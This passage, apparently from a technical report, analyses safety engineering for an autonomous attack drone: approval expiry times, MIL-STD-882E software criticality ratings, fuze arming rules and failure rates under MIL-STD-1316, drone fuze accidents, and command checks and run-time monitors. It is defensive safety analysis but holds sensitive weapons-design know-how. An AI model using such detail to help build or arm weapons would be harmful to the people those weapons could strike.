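How long should an approval last? Suppose the operator approves a truck at a particular position and has checked its surroundings out to 300 metres. If the truck can drive at 10 metres a second, or 36 kilometres an hour, it can reach the edge of that circle in

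300 metres ÷ 10 metres a second = 30 seconds.

After that, if the aircraft has lost sight of the truck, the truck may have left the area the operator checked. If the truck were moving at 20 metres a second, the limit would be 15 seconds. Giving the operator five minutes at the original speed would require a circle with a radius of 3 kilometres. That circle would cover a hundred times as much ground, too much for anyone to check from one picture.

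The 30 seconds must start when the camera takes the picture, because the truck may have moved since then. One of the department's examples under DSP-6 includes a time stamp on sensor data as part of target selection. Suppose the picture takes 2 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 12 seconds to check it and send the commands, the last command takes 2 seconds to reach the aircraft, and the dive lasts 10 seconds. The strike then comes 26 seconds after the picture. A five-second break in the link would delay it to 31 seconds, so the aircraft must not begin the dive. Checking only whether the approval has expired at the start of the dive would miss this, because nine seconds would still remain.

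If the aircraft keeps the truck in view, it can check directly whether the truck has left the circle, so the operator could reasonably give the aircraft more time. But the approval also depended on what was near the truck, and that can change even if the truck doesn't move.

Expiry doesn't stop other vehicles from entering the circle either. An ambulance just outside it when the camera took the picture can be inside a second later. If the aircraft loses the truck and finds a vehicle in the circle after 20 seconds, the approval is still valid, but the vehicle may not be the truck. So the aircraft needs to recognise the approved truck again before it dives.

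In the preset version, the authorisation lasts two hours, 240 times as long. It covers a type of vehicle, so a truck that moves within the search area doesn't invalidate it. But the commander's knowledge of everything else in the area goes out of date. A friendly unit driving at 10 metres a second can cover 72 kilometres in two hours, so a planner who found no friendly radars nearby at launch can't rely on that for the whole flight. The time limit should depend on how soon friendly forces or civilians could arrive, and fuel should only shorten it.

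### How MIL-STD-882E rates software

Once the table assigns decisions to software, engineers must decide how thoroughly to check it. US programmes use MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) with Change 1.

Change 1 added provisions on civilian harm to the standard. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, defence officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) list a new definition and a direction to include requirements for reducing such harm in system specifications. They report no change to the software tables. Change 1 also moved some paragraphs, so a contract that cites paragraph numbers from the 2012 text may now refer to the wrong paragraphs.

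A larger revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a technical working group found 62 gaps in the standard. If the department decided to keep and revise it, the Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, which does not appear to have come out yet.

For most hazards, the Department of Defense standard combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software, it combines severity with the degree of control the software has, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't come from historical data.

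Mishaps fall into four severity categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or irreversible significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. Critical mishaps include those that could cause permanent partial disability or losses from $1 million up to $10 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps cause lesser injuries and losses.

A strike on the wrong vehicle is classed as catastrophic because it could kill someone. A strike that could kill fifty people at a clinic falls into the same category as one that could kill a single driver. Severity therefore can't separate a lethal weapon's worst errors from the rest, so the rating depends entirely on how much control the software has.

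The standard has five software control categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls hardware that could cause a mishap, and whoever is in control has no opportunity to detect the problem and intervene safely.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also covers displays that tell an operator to take a predetermined action at once to prevent a mishap.
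3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands that someone else must complete, or provides safety-critical information for critical decisions. The system also has several independent ways to catch a fault.
4. Influential: the software provides safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact.

These names are easy to confuse with those in Directive 3000.09. The directive classifies a whole weapon by who selects its targets, while the standard classifies one software function by who could stop its errors. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore contain software in the autonomous category.

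The category and the severity together give a software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, meaning how deeply engineers must analyse and verify the software. Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth safety testing and an analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. Index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the function has no effect on safety.

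The index measures the work required, so a low index does not mean that the design is unacceptable. The risk still has to be assessed afterwards.

These one-line tasks are too vague for a contract, since "in-depth" could mean ten test flights or a thousand. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) provides a table of more specific tasks, which a programme may tailor if both the buyer and the developer approve. According to the guide, a safety programme will probably fall short if the statement of work leaves out the developer's safety tasks and the documents to deliver. Citing MIL-STD-882E without naming tasks isn't enough, because only its definitions and general requirements then apply. The contract must separately name the functional hazard analysis, which identifies the software functions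 that need a rating.

### Rating the identification software

In the preset version, the identification software belongs in category 1 for the hazard of attacking the wrong vehicle, because nobody can intervene if it mistakes a civilian weather station for a radar truck while the link is down. Category 1 combined with catastrophic severity gives an index of 1.

The run-time monitor would let the attack on the weather station proceed, because the station is inside the search area and the attack would come before the deadline. This weakens the argument a manufacturer might make for category 2, that the monitor is an independent safety mechanism. Choosing category 2 also wouldn't reduce the work required, because categories 1 and 2 both produce index 1 when the severity is catastrophic.

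Now suppose the operator must approve the strike and has good independent information, including a picture clear enough to judge without the software's label and another aircraft's report of where the radar signal came from. The identification software then fits category 3, and the index is 2. Removing the operator's consent changes the index to 1, a more rigorous level that adds an analysis of the code.

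This increase seems small for such a large transfer of authority. It may add even less if the identification software is a neural network, because most of what the network does depends on numbers it learned from examples, not on instructions an engineer can read. Code analysis would still be useful for the ordinary software around the network, such as the part that converts a position in the picture into map coordinates.

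The software that enforces expiry has to meet index 1 in both versions. It matters most when the link has failed and nobody can cancel an old approval. If the software also fails then, the aircraft could dive on whatever has replaced the truck. The program is small and compares times and positions, so engineers can analyse its code line by line.

Some aircraft may be able to switch between the two versions. The 2021 safety guide calls this flexible autonomy, and its notes to PSP-6 call for assessing the safety-significant functions in every combination of capabilities. An aircraft that can operate in the preset version therefore needs index 1 identification software, even if its first buyer intends to approve every strike.

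### When the operator knows only what the software reports

The index of 2 depended on the operator having independent information. If the link is too slow for pictures, the operator receives only a map position and the words "radar vehicle, 94 per cent", and has to approve or refuse. Because the software only advises, it might seem to deserve a lower rating than software that selects the target itself.

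An analyst could even propose category 4, because the aircraft won't attack without approval and so the operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap. Combined with catastrophic severity, category 4 gives index 3, which removes the requirement to analyze the design and the code.

Read strictly, the definitions exclude software that advises on a lethal strike from Category 4 (influential). That category covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only where the possible mishap is marginal or negligible, and advice on a lethal strike is safety-critical. The matrix still has a cell for influential software with catastrophic consequences, although nothing belongs there under the definitions. Anyone who consults the matrix without the definitions may well use that cell.

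Category 3 doesn't fit either, because it assumes redundant sources of information and several independent mechanisms, and this operator has neither. The second part of category 2 comes closer, but it describes a display, such as a fire warning, that prompts someone to prevent a mishap, while this display prompts someone to approve a strike. No category in the standard clearly describes a display that is the operator's only source of advice on whether to kill.

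The rating of an error should disregard the operator's consent if the operator couldn't detect the error. If the software labels a weather station a radar truck and the operator sees only that label, the operator has no reason to refuse, so the software should have the same category 1 and index 1 as in the preset version.

The operator's consent still has some value, because an operator who knows that a friendly battery is at that map position can refuse, whatever the target's label. The rating can count this as protection against attacks on units whose positions the operator knows, but not against attacks on misidentified civilian objects. Assessing each hazard separately takes longer than assigning the software a single category, but it prevents the operator's knowledge of one danger from counting as protection against another.

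The standard allows the stricter rating. In its software guidance, the department lets programmes tailor the matrix if the result requires at least as much rigour as the original and is formally approved.

Too little time can also undermine a category 3 rating, which assumes that whatever catches a fault can respond soon enough. The 30-second approval left the operator 12 seconds to study the picture and send the commands. A shorter expiry would protect better against a moving truck but leave less time to notice a mistake, so before setting the expiry, a programme should check whether the operator can still do the job that justified the lower rating. Even with enough time, people tend to accept a machine's suggestion, which is called automation bias.

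If the programme skips the work that the index requires, the department also uses the index to record the software's contribution to risk, as high for index 1, serious for index 2 and medium for index 3. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Rating the sole source of target information at index 3 would therefore reduce the required work and also lower the risk recorded if that work were skipped.

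Another table in the department's guidance is harder to satisfy with a nominal human check, because it rates a software defect by the independent safeguards that remain to prevent a mishap. For a catastrophic mishap, the risk is high if no independent interlock or human action remains, serious if one remains, and low only if three remain. A defect in the identification software would thus create a serious risk even with a well-informed operator, and a high risk if the operator could only repeat the software's answer.

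### Where the rigour tasks may fall short

The warning in the 2021 safety guide that software analysis may not keep up with autonomous functions is about these rigour tasks. More than five years ago, the Department of Defense wrote that the tasks, together with testing and verification, were sufficient "for now".

A function that learns from examples can be hard to verify because it may have no software specification. An engineer can check a navigation program against a written rule, such as never crossing the boundary, but nobody can write a complete rule for what a radar truck looks like under a net at dusk, so developers use learning instead. Finite testing can't guarantee that every possible outcome will appear, and further learning after the tests can invalidate their results.

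The department's view of how much engineers can verify seems to have changed while it was preparing the guide. A chart in the 2018 briefing *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* labelled machine learning "non-verifiable". The corresponding chart in the 2021 edition labels artificial intelligence "partially verifiable", which is more useful only if a programme states which part it has verified.

The department warns that a shortfall in the rigour tasks could make it impossible to certify the software, and then the whole system. Its proposed protections include control or oversight by an operator, limits on the area and duration of a function, and run-time monitors where human control isn't feasible. It says these reduce the risk and severity of mishaps but don't fully prevent them. In the preset version, the area and time limits can prevent a misidentification in the excluded village or after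 the two hours are up. Within those limits, the weather station's safety still depends on the identification software, and completing every index 1 task won't show how often that software would mistake the station for a radar truck.

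## Keeping the warhead safe until it is meant to arm

A warhead that can detonate without permission is dangerous even if the operator decides not to fire. The safe-and-arm device is meant to prevent this. The US requirements for it are much older than any policy on autonomy, and the main ones are in MIL-STD-1316, the military's design standard for fuzes. DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing by US Army engineers, recounts that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism and were prone to unintended detonation. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent signs of a real launch before a fuze could arm, and that rule still applies.

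The current edition is *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), which received an additional notice in 2023. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes the main requirements of the draft, so a contract should take its exact wording from the published standard.

### What must happen before a fuze arms

A fuze needs at least two independent safety features. It may arm only through a sequence of actions that follows from sensing the weapon's environment during and after launch. An environment is a physical condition, such as the high acceleration of a shell in a gun barrel. A command or a cable coming loose is an event and does not count as an environment.

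Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, tests engineers on this distinction with a proposal for a missile. In the proposal, a launch signal arrives, the cable to the launcher disconnects, and the missile's guidance computer reports several seconds of strong acceleration. The quiz treats the proposal as invalid, partly because the launch signal and the cable disconnection are events, and partly because the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly.

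Because arming depends on sensed environments, nobody should be able to arm an assembled fuze by hand, for example on a workbench. People may still operate individual safety features, such as by pulling out a pin before flight. The previous edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires designers to make accidental operation of these features as unlikely as possible.

The fuze must then wait to arm until the weapon has covered the safe separation distance, beyond which a detonation poses an acceptable hazard to the launcher and its crew. This wait is the arming delay. Lalbahadur compares safe separation to the gap between two cars travelling at 50 miles an hour that need five car lengths between them. By that comparison, a fuze can arm after 5.1 lengths but not after three.

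Janow adds that the control of safety features must be functionally isolated from the munition's other functions. Where isolation is technically impossible, any component or software program that helps to enable a safety feature counts as part of the fuze and must meet the standard.

### How often a fuze may fail

The standard limits two failures separately: arming too early and detonating too early. DEVCOM Armaments Center gives these limits for launched munitions.

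| Phase | Arming too early | Detonating too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The limit on arming is stricter before launch because people may handle the weapon for years. It loosens once launch has begun, because the weapon is moving away and an armed fuze still needs something to set it off.

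A failure rate of one in a million makes sense even for cheap drones because militaries want so many of them. DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* reports that US forces have made urgent requests for drones in the hundreds of thousands. Among 300,000 fuzes, that rate means an expected 0.3 failures before launch, compared with 300 at a rate of one in a thousand.

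No programme can afford to handle and drop millions of fuzes to measure such a rate, and *MIL-STD-1316E* calls for verification by test and analysis "to the extent practical". Most of the proof therefore comes from fault tree analysis, which uses a diagram of every combination of faults that could lead to an accident, with a probability for each.

### Two features and a shared cause

Suppose each of two safety features fails once in a thousand fuzes, and the fuze arms by accident only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

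1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Two fairly ordinary parts thus meet a limit that neither comes close to meeting alone. The multiplication works only if nothing can disable both. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from a single cause, and Janow's example is heat. Assume that one in every hundred failures of either feature comes from a cause that takes out the other as well. The chance of losing both is now

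(0.01 × 0.001) + (0.00099 × 0.00099) ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven in a million, eleven times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

Even if better parts cut each feature's failure rate to one in ten thousand fuzes, the total would still be slightly over the limit. The independent part of the sum would fall a hundredfold, but the shared part would fall only tenfold, to one in a million. A programme in this position would do better to look for what the two features have in common, such as a power supply, a circuit board, a sensor or a line of code.

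Army reviewers' guidance is stricter about software, leading analysts to give it and microprocessor logic a failure probability of around 100 per cent, according to DEVCOM Armaments Center. The analyst then checks whether the remaining features meet the limit on their own. This avoids disputes over how often a complicated program fails and shows whether the design depends on that program for its safety.

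When either of two faults can cause an accident, analysts often add their probabilities, which is accurate for small numbers but gives a total above 100 per cent once the sum includes a software term. The exact formula for probabilities A and B is A + B − (A × B). DEVCOM Armaments Center gives the right formula but calls it "exclusive or", which in logic leaves out the case where both faults occur. An analyst who took that label literally and chose an exclusive-or gate in a fault tree program would understate the risk.

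### Barriers and energy breaks

A warhead detonates through an explosive train, in which a small initiator sets off progressively larger charges. A safe-and-arm device can interrupt that train in two ways.

In an interrupted explosive train, a physical barrier keeps an accidental firing of the sensitive first explosive from setting off the rest. The fuze arms when the barrier moves away. Lalbahadur quotes Revision F of the standard as treating the fuze as armed once the barrier's position lets 0.5 per cent or more of initiations through, at 95 per cent confidence. A fuze whose barrier stops only 99 initiations out of 100 therefore counts as armed.

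A non-interrupted explosive train has no moving barrier, so its safety depends on keeping firing energy away from the initiator. It may contain only approved explosives. The fuze counts as armed when the available energy reaches the highest level the initiator can reliably withstand without firing. Electronic safe-and-arm devices often use this arrangement, and their armed state is not visible because it is defined by an amount of energy.

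The standard compensates with energy breaks, which are interruptions in the path of the firing energy. In Janow's account, at least two safety features must control at least three breaks. At least one break must work statically, by holding a position, and at least one dynamically, which means that something must keep driving it. A part stuck in one position can't produce that continuous drive. At least two separate logic devices must share the control, so that one faulty chip can't close every break.

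The same reasoning explains the preference for energy from the launch. A fuze that draws its arming energy from the launch has none while it is in storage. If designers use a battery instead, they must show that no battery failure would make the fuze exceed the permitted rates.

### Why a small drone fits badly

A fuze can easily detect that a shell has been fired, because the shell accelerates violently, spins and leaves the gun, and almost nothing that happens in a truck or warehouse resembles this. The example aircraft takes off so gently that its acceleration may be no greater than that from a bump in the road, and strong wind over a parked aircraft can resemble slow flight. Its designers still need two environments for the fuze to sense that handling, transport and weather don't reproduce.

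If the fuze relied on the autopilot to confirm that the aircraft is flying, a single software error could falsify the speed, height and distance readings together. One computer produces all three, so they are not independent signs of flight. Under the isolation rule, the autopilot would also become part of the fuze and have to meet the fuze standard, which few drone makers would want.

Safe separation is also harder to ensure for an unmanned aircraft than for a shell. Suppose the safe distance for this warhead is 300 metres. A shell travelling at 600 metres a second covers that in half a second and keeps moving away. The aircraft, climbing out at 20 metres a second, takes 15 seconds if it flies straight. If it circles over the launch site to gain height, a 15-second timer would expire with the ground crew directly below. The arming delay therefore has to depend on distance from the people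 it protects, and the aircraft will later fly back towards them.

A radio command to arm is an event, so it can't replace a sensed environment. It can be added without difficulty as an extra condition, on top of two environments and a delay. But a designer who finds only one trustworthy environment in a gentle take-off will be tempted to count the command as the second safety feature. The fuze's safety would then depend partly on the radio link and the software behind it.

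### Guidance for remotely controlled fuzes

US and NATO standards bodies have been writing fuzing rules for armed drones. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) describes a new document, JOTP-057, which gives guidance and requirements for developing, testing and delivering "safe and recoverable" remotely controlled fuzing for these drones. Recoverable fuzing differs from what the classic fuze rules assume, which is that the weapon won't return after launch.

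The briefing names JOTP-057 as a recent accomplishment but does not give its publication date or list its criteria. It describes fuze safety requirements as mandatory and guidance for unmanned aircraft as optional, depending on whether the guidance applies. A buyer who wants to hold a manufacturer to JOTP-057 should therefore write it into the contract and not assume that meeting it permits departures from MIL-STD-1316.

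The NATO counterpart is STANAG 4809, on safety design requirements for remotely controlled safe-and-arm systems. Ostar-Exel and Picinic listed it for ratification in September 2026, when NATO's initiation systems team was due to meet in Stockholm. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that it was ratified, so a programme should treat it as a draft until its national representative says otherwise. NATO's general fuze standard, STANAG 4187, is much older, and its latest version was issued in June 2022.

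Janow expected an edition of STANAG 4187 to eventually replace the US standard, MIL-STD-1316, but that hasn't happened, and Revision F is still the edition to cite. By August 2026 the US working group had instead started on Revision G. AI, complex logic devices and unmanned munitions were among the developments affecting the group's standards.

Two related standards may also apply to the example aircraft. MIL-STD-1901 covers the ignition of rocket motors, so it would matter if a rocket booster launched the aircraft. MIL-STD-1911 covers explosives that people put in place by hand, and Ostar-Exel and Picinic include it in their guidance for drones because it deals with manual operations. The current edition of MIL-STD-1901 dates from 2002 and that of MIL-STD-1911 from 1998, and both are being revised.

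### Power and AI

DSP-4 in the 2021 safety guide calls for verifiable measures that isolate the aircraft's power from the weapon until somebody intends to use it. A short circuit in chafed wiring can't fire a weapon that has no power. Under the precept, the fuze should also not arm or function early even if "any or all" of its electrical safety features fail in a credible way. That is hard to achieve when every barrier in the fuze is electronic, so there is good reason to ask what each break does when it loses its own power or control.

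OSP-4 calls for energising weapons as late as possible. On a two-hour search, powering the fuze at launch would leave it live for the whole flight, including the return if the search finds no target. Powering it only after the operator approves a truck shortens the exposure to seconds but uses up scarce time. The 30-second approval worked out earlier left four seconds to spare, so a fuze that has to arm before the dive begins must do so within those four seconds. A fuze that can arm during the dive has longer, but a failure to arm would then show up too late to call off the attack in an orderly way.

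One question in Lalbahadur's quiz is whether power should reach the fuze's safety system as late as possible. There is a case for answering "maybe", because a completely unpowered electronic fuze can't report its condition, and DSP-4 also calls for weapon safety status to be sent to whoever controls the aircraft. Designers can delay arming power and still get status reports by using separate supplies for the two, provided that energy can't leak from one to the other.

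The Department of Defense says in its precept on AI that weapons and the systems that prepare them to release energy "cannot be controlled by AI functionality", and that AI should not be able to subvert the safety features for arming. The preset version of the example aircraft complies with the rule on arming if the run-time monitor uses only position, time and weapon status. Its identification software contributes to the decision to fire, which is harder to reconcile with the precept and needs the written justification required for any departure.

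One way to check the arming half is to set the probability in the fault tree that the AI requests arming at the worst possible moment to 100 per cent. If the rest of the design still meets the limits in the table, safety doesn't depend on the AI. A design passes this test easily if the AI can only add a reason not to arm, but fails if the AI's output replaces a missing launch environment.

### A common device for many drones

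The US Army doesn't want each drone maker to solve this problem separately. Barth (2026), in *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us*, describes the HEX, an electronic safe-and-arm device from the Army's Armaments Center that fits a range of interchangeable warheads. It arms in sequence and guides the user through preparation and firing with prompts in the drone pilot's goggles. The HEX was tested successfully in spring 2026 and was still in testing in August.

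The HEX is part of Picatinny CLIK, a wider design standard for attaching warheads to small drones. The Army planned to transition the standard in 2027, according to *Picatinny Arsenal hosts Picatinny CLIK Industry Day to advance UAS payload integration*. According to another Army article, *Lethal unmanned aerial systems*, the centre is developing a safe-and-arm device for drones that complies with MIL-STD-1316. Barth does not say whether the HEX meets MIL-STD-1316 yet.

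A shared device has a safety advantage because specialists can examine one design thoroughly rather than fifty briefly, but any mistake in it affects the whole fleet. The HEX recognises which warhead is fitted and adjusts its safety settings. That recognition deserves particular scrutiny because a larger warhead needs a longer safe separation, and mistaking it for a smaller one could shorten the arming delay. If the reading is uncertain, the cautious response would be to default to the longest delay or refuse to arm.

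The demand for speed will put pressure on all of these safety measures. Ben Harris, who heads the National Armaments Consortium, told DefenseScoop that modified versions of systems already proved safe could appear within 12 months, but that a new type of fuze would be more complicated. He expected the government to focus "jealously" on safety and industry to object when a requirement slowed production. Reviewers also face a 30-day deadline for small drones.

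### Accidents on the ground

On 24 September 2026 an Israeli attack drone crashed inside a military post in northern Gaza just after take-off. It exploded when its two operators approached it, Ben Kimon reported in *2 IDF reservists killed after drone malfunctions, explodes in Gaza* (2026). Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026) adds that the men, both certified and experienced, had first switched off the remote control. With the remote off, the drone's safety mechanism was supposed to prevent an explosion. Without a bomb disposal team, they then picked up the drone to move it away from the other soldiers, and it exploded, killing them both.

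The army suspended use of its attack drones and later extended the freeze to 4 October, according to Ben Kimon's *IDF extends attack-drone freeze after explosion killed two reservists* (2026). No findings appear to be public, so it is unknown whether the fuze had armed or what caused the explosion. The accident does show the weakness of assuming a weapon is safe because its controller is off. Switching off the controller stops new commands, but it doesn't by itself put a barrier back or drain energy already stored in a fuze.

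The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* relays a report by the broadcaster N12 that drones of this type, the Atalef, had already failed to detonate at least seven times. Three more had exploded in 2025 while soldiers examined them. In response, the army had told soldiers not to approach or move a fallen drone and to call bomb disposal. The advice was sensible, but it required soldiers to leave a live charge among their friends, and the operators disregarded it, as many people would. System safety standards rank procedures last among remedies for this kind of reason.

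The Atalef had been in service since the start of the war, so it was not a workshop improvisation. It is less clear how improvised the weapons were in two other accidents. In one, Special Forces soldiers in the United States were troubleshooting a small drone when an explosive detonated as someone was disconnecting it, leaving one soldier with cuts and a concussion. The Daily Beast's *Secret Memo Calls Out Pentagon Pete for Drone ‘Mishaps’*, citing CBS News, reports that an Army explosives safety specialist blamed the rush to produce cheap drones for the neglect of "basic explosive safety principles".

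The explosion happened inside a building, according to AlterNet's *Army specialist warns Pentagon basic safeguards 'are being ignored'*. An Army centre said it had received no request to investigate, and that an accident qualifies only if it causes enough damage to equipment, a permanent injury or a death. The memo's broad charge rests on one specialist's judgement, but the threshold is troubling either way. A fuze that goes off while a technician unplugs it has failed in the phase where the failure limit is one in a million. How badly the technician is hurt is largely luck, so a programme that counts only serious accidents will miss most of the evidence that its fuzes fall short.

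An interceptor drone's munition exploded in Ukraine's Khmelnytskyi region, killing two soldiers and injuring a third as they tried to repel a Russian drone attack. Ukrinform's *Explosion of interceptor drone munition in Khmelnytskyi region kills two soldiers* and Euromaidan Press's *Two Ukrainian soldiers died during Russian drone attack* both cite the State Bureau of Investigation, which opened a case and seized the control panels for analysis. The seizure suggests investigators wanted to examine the command side as well as the munition, but it doesn't establish that a command caused the explosion.

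### Bringing an unused warhead home

Most of the example aircraft's flights may end with the warhead still aboard. The fuze standard counts failures until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. On this aircraft, friendly forces stop needing protection on the way out but need it again when the aircraft returns two hours later. If a programme applied the limit for the period just after launch, one in a thousand, to the return as well, 200 aircraft making 20 returns each would be expected to bring back about four armed warheads. With a limit of one in a million, the expected number would be 0.004.

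Even at the strict rate, the risk of failure adds up when a fuze is reused. The standard sets its limit per fuze, but a reused fuze can fail in any cycle of loading, flight and recovery. At one in a million per cycle, the risk over a lifetime of 50 cycles is about one in 20,000. The specification should therefore state whether the limit covers one flight or the fuze's whole life.

In the simplest case, the aircraft finds no target and never receives an arm command. The warhead is unarmed, but it may be less safe than it was in storage. The fuze has sensed a launch and flown past its safe separation distance, so some of its safety features may already have disengaged. Janow's list of terms for Revision F includes "partially armed", "partially de-armed" and "de-armed" for such conditions. A status display that shows only "armed" or "safe" would not tell the ground crew whether every safety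 feature is back in place, which they need to know.

If an attack is called off after the warhead has armed, a physical barrier has to be able to return to its original position, and an electronic device has to get rid of its firing energy. MIL-STD-1316E required that energy to be gone within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or the end of the fuze's armed life. According to Janow, Revision F replaces the 30-minute limit with a time as short as practical. Neither trigger clearly covers an operator who calls off an attack while the fuze is still working. The requirement for this aircraft should list an aborted attack as a trigger and set a time limit well short of the flight home.

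Under DSP-12, the crew should be able to identify the weapon as safe on recovery, and the design should take account of the people and equipment at the landing site. An indicator on the fuze meets only part of this, because the warhead sits inside the body and anyone close enough to read a small flag is far inside the 300-metre circle. The aircraft needs to report the fuze's condition by radio before it approaches, and the crew needs a second indication, visible from cover, that doesn't rely on the same sensor or software. Under DSP-4, a reusable system should also warn of faults before anyone reloads it.

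If the two indications disagree, or the link is down and the report doesn't arrive, OSP-2 requires everyone to assume the warhead is armed. A hard landing may set off an armed impact fuze, so the aircraft shouldn't land beside its crew in that condition. OSP-7 provides for alternative recovery points, including zones set aside for self-destruction or disposal. The commander has to choose such a zone before launch, because the radio may not be working when the zone is needed, and has to accept that the aircraft may be lost there.

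## Checking commands, aborting an attack and handling a lost link

A fuze protects against accidental arming, but it can't detect that an arm command was meant for a different aircraft or was sent to attack a truck that has since driven off. Software on the aircraft has to catch those errors before a command reaches the weapon. Under DSP-2, an unmanned system should accept commands only from its control entity and perform only valid ones, which the Department of Defense defines as those the system is allowed or able to perform in its current mode.

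### Five checks on an arm command

When the example aircraft receives a command to arm its warhead, its software first checks the sender. The aircraft should obey only one authorised controller at a time, so that two people can't give it conflicting orders. The software therefore needs to check that the sender is currently in control, as well as that the message is genuine, because an operator who handed over control ten minutes ago still has a genuine control station.

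The next check is the weapon's identifier. Under the notes to DSP-4, each weapon or platform should respond only to arm and fire commands that contain its own identifier. A unit may have three of these aircraft in the air at once, and a command meant for the one above the truck must not arm the one coming in to land.

The software then compares the command with the aircraft's present state. An arm command makes sense when the aircraft is over the search area with an approved target, but never when it is on a workbench. DSP-7 calls for the aircraft to reject a command that doesn't suit its state and for the control station to prevent the operator from sending it. Both checks are useful because the station may be relying on a status report sent before the link last broke.

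The software next checks that the operator issued the arm command before the fire command. The aircraft should be able to determine the order in which the messages were issued, not just the order in which they arrived, because on a faulty link a repeated message can arrive after a later one. Last, the software checks that the command is still within its time limit, here 30 seconds from when the camera took the picture.

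If any check fails, the aircraft should not perform the command. It should report the failure and the reason for it, or the operator may send the same command again. It should also take a predefined action. The Department of Defense gives "do nothing" as one example, which suits an arm command rejected during a search but is a poor response to an expired fire command, because the aircraft would keep circling with an armed warhead.

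Engineers can remove these checks without noticing. In one of the department's examples, they remove the remote-control function from an unmanned aircraft and, with it, the verification of all messages. The aircraft then does not detect a corrupted message, its software becomes unstable, and the aircraft fails. Switching the example aircraft from the approval version to the preset version could also remove the message checks if they belong to the remote-control software.

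According to the notes to PSP-5, an unmanned system should never override human control. Taken literally, this conflicts with DSP-2, because an aircraft that rejects a command has overridden its sender. The two are compatible if the aircraft applies strict checks to commands that make it more dangerous and lenient checks to commands that make it safer. It should accept an abort in any state, without requiring an earlier message. It must still verify that the sender is authorised, or anyone able to imitate an authorised sender could end the mission.

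None of this catches a valid command based on an error. If the operator mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the arm command will still pass all five checks.

### Two messages from two actions

Arming and firing need two messages from two separate actions by the control entity, and the Department of Defense wants each message to be independent, unique and validated. Its example is a ground vehicle with smoke grenades, where the operator has to take several actions to fire one so that bumping a control doesn't set it off. A single "engage" button that sent both messages would not give this protection, because one accidental press would be enough to send them.

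The notes to DSP-4 add that "both messages should not originate within the UxS launching platform" (UxS means unmanned system). This could mean that at least one message must come from outside the platform, or that neither may come from within it. The second reading would rule out any weapon that fires while out of contact, but OSP-8 allows software to consent to firing under criteria the operator has set or verified. The first reading is therefore more plausible, and a contract should state it explicitly.

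The rule applies to the example aircraft, though a manufacturer might also argue that it doesn't because the aircraft carries its warhead into the target and never launches anything. The rule ensures that no single fault aboard can both arm and fire the weapon, and a single fault could do both in this aircraft too.

The approval version complies easily because the operator sends both messages. The preset version needs a second source while its link is down, and there are several options.

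The operator could send the arm command while the link still works, and the aircraft could store it without executing it until the run-time monitor permits an attack, so the warhead would stay unarmed during the search. This meets the wording, but an hour-old command doesn't account for anything that has happened since it was sent, and a single fault on the aircraft might both release the stored arm command and generate the fire command.

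A second aircraft within short radio range could send one of the messages instead. That message would at least be current, and a broken computer in one aircraft couldn't fire the weapon alone. But two aircraft with the same identification software would probably make the same mistake about the same weather station.

Alternatively, two separate onboard computers with different software and power supplies could generate the messages, with a deviation from the precept recorded. Combined with a stored arm command, this is probably the best case for the preset version.

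The aircraft could also break off the attack whenever it has no link, and a programme that can accept this needs no deviation. Radar trucks will often still be in the district the next day, so breaking off may sacrifice less military advantage than it first appears.

### Run-time monitors

Command checks deal with bad orders from outside, but in the preset version the plan to attack comes from the aircraft's own software. The department's remedy is a deterministic checkpoint, which can be built in software as a run-time monitor. The complex software proposes a plan, such as a dive on a truck at a certain position. The monitor then checks whether the position is inside the search area, whether the strike would come before the deadline, whether the reported type of target is on the permitted list and whether a current authorisation covers the attack. If any check fails, the attack doesn't happen.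 In the 2018 briefing *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, Jeffrey Fornoff of the US Army said that whoever assigns a task sets limits on it when issuing it and checks them again once the software has produced its plan.

The department models its approach on F3269, a civil aviation standard from the standards organisation ASTM, and cites the 2017 edition. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, well-proven controller protects a system from a more capable controller that nobody can fully verify.

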